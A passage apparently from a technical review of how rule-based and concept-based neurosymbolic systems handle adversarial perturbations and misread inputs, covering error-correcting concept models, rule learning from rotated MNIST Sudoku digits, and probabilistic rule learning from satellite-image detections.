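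Chen and Zhao made error correction possible by allowing only certain rows of digits, chosen so that any two rows with different sums differ in all five positions. Each digit alone then determines the sum, so a system in effect reads the same information five times and can ignore one or two wrong readings. In ordinary addition, changing a single digit changes the sum, so *d* is 1 and errors cannot be corrected.

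Error correction also creates excessive invariance outside the permitted rows. If the data contained only 11111, 22222 and so on, the system would treat 11112 as a misread 11111 and answer 5, although the digits add up to 6. Chen and Zhao tested the extreme case of letting the system correct all five digits. Its answer then no longer depended on the image, so accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack.

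Real attributes are also less independent than digits in separate images. On a selection of traffic signs, attacking one attribute also made the readings of others less accurate, perhaps because the network had learned that white signs are diamonds. The circuits' advantage over the other concept models shrank as the attacks became stronger. Training the network on perturbed images reduced this problem. In the full collection of signs, some classes differ in only one attribute, so the method could not correct any errors there without additional attributes.

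Chen and Zhao compared different final stages in concept-based models but did not include an ordinary network without concepts, so their results do not show whether concepts make a classifier more robust.

### Learning rules from misread images

The systems discussed so far in this section start with a rule or a table, or learn probabilities from correctly labelled attributes. Others learn rules from the output of a network that is sometimes wrong. Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2021), in *NSL*, combined a network trained on MNIST digits with FastLAS, the traditional rule learner mentioned earlier. The network reads the digits in each training example, and FastLAS looks for the set of rules with the lowest cost:

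cost = number of conditions in the rules + penalties for the examples they fail to explain.

The penalty for leaving an example unexplained depends on the network's least confident reading in it. Suppose the system multiplies this confidence by 10, and explaining one odd example would take five extra conditions. If the least confident reading has a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 4, which is less than the five conditions, so the system leaves the example unexplained. If the probability is 0.9, the penalty is 9, so the system adds the conditions, which can produce a bad rule if the reading is wrong.

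One task was to decide whether a partly filled 4 by 4 Sudoku board was valid, with an MNIST image for each digit. To cause misreadings, Cunnington and colleagues rotated every digit by 90 degrees in some of the training boards. This changed the pixels greatly but not the board's correct label. They tested the learned rules on boards with the true digits.

The rules were more accurate than a neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) at every proportion of rotated boards. The neural network needed 4,000 training boards to do about as well as the rules did with 320. All the methods received the output of a network that reads digits, so better digit recognition doesn't explain the difference. But the rule learner was given the layout of a Sudoku board, which the neural network had to learn from examples.

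On a simpler task, classifying animals from features such as the number of legs, the random forest slightly outperformed the rules at some levels of rotation. Weighting by confidence began to help only when about 40% of the training examples were rotated. When there were fewer misreadings, preferring short rules was enough to cope with them, as it was for ∂ILP with wrong labels.

When Cunnington and colleagues rotated the same share of boards in the test as in training, the rules did best until about 40% of the boards were rotated. At 50%, the neural network did well on these boards but no better than guessing on boards with the true digits. It had apparently learned how the rotated digits were misread instead of the rules of Sudoku. Such a network would look robust in a test with only the kind of damage seen in training. The researchers have since replaced this work with an updated version,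 FF-NSL.

#### Keeping the detector's uncertainty

In *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation*, Hillerström and Burghouts (2024) let the rule learner use probabilities directly. Their system, Propper, learns rules from satellite images. A pretrained network detects objects and gives each one a confidence score, and the program calculates relations such as "is on" from the objects' positions. The rule it has to find is that a picture shows a vehicle on a bridge.

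Propper multiplies the probabilities of all the conditions joined by AND. If the network gives the vehicle a probability of 0.7 and the bridge 0.8, and the relation "is on" has a probability of 0.9, the rule holds with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. A traditional rule learner cannot use these probabilities and has to discard every detection below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, it would discard the vehicle and the rule would fail. With a threshold of 0.69, the rule would hold, but a small change that lowered the confidence in the vehicle to 0.68 would make it fail. In Propper, the same change would lower the rule's probability only from 0.50 to 0.49.

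Multiplying the probabilities of a rule's conditions only delays the decision, because the final answer still needs a threshold. Strong evidence for one condition can make up for weak evidence for another, but multiplication also penalises long rules, since five conditions with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.59.

Hillerström and Burghouts report that Propper can learn such patterns from as few as eight examples, and that it outperforms both a rule learner that handles only true and false values and a graph neural network, a type of network designed for data about objects and their relations. The test set for vehicles on bridges contains only 11 positive images and 297 negative ones, so finding one more or one fewer positive changes the share found by nine percentage points, and a classifier that always answers "no" is 96% accurate. The detections are uncertain because the objects are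 small and crowded, not because the researchers altered the images, so the experiment measures learning from imperfect detections rather than sensitivity to small changes.

### The rule, the labels or an easier task

These studies altered different things, gave the rule-based systems different kinds of help and compared them with different alternatives.

| Study | What was altered | Compared with | Help built into the rule-based or concept-based system |
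|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | Pixels | The same network with a learned final stage | The rule |
| Zhang and colleagues | The generator's random numbers or concepts | An ordinary network of the same type | Labelled concepts |
| Chen and Zhao | Pixels | Other concept-based models | Labelled attributes and well-separated classes |
| Cunnington and colleagues | Orientation of digits | A neural network and a random forest | The layout of the board |
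| Hillerström and Burghouts | Nothing | Another rule learner and a graph neural network | Objects and their relations |

Extra labels cannot explain the digit results of Richards and colleagues, because both of their systems learned from the same sums and counts. Labels may matter in other experiments. Richards and colleagues cite work by Sitawarin and colleagues in which one network predicted symbolic features and a second network classified them. This system was more robust to worst-case perturbations. It had no fixed rule, so intermediate features can improve robustness without one.

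In Chen and Zhao's experiments, the other concept-based models also predicted labelled concepts, so labels alone do not explain the difference. The error-correcting version gained most on the digit tasks, where the restricted rows made each digit redundant, and much of that gain depends on the task being easier.

The strongest evidence for a benefit from the rule itself therefore comes from adding and counting digits under a weak attack. Even there, the rule both supplies exact arithmetic and makes the network reduce each image to ten digit probabilities before combining them. A useful control would be a network that keeps the ten probabilities per image but learns how to combine them from examples. The benefit would come from reading the digits separately if attack success on three-digit sums stayed near 7%, and from the exact arithmetic if it rose to 18%.
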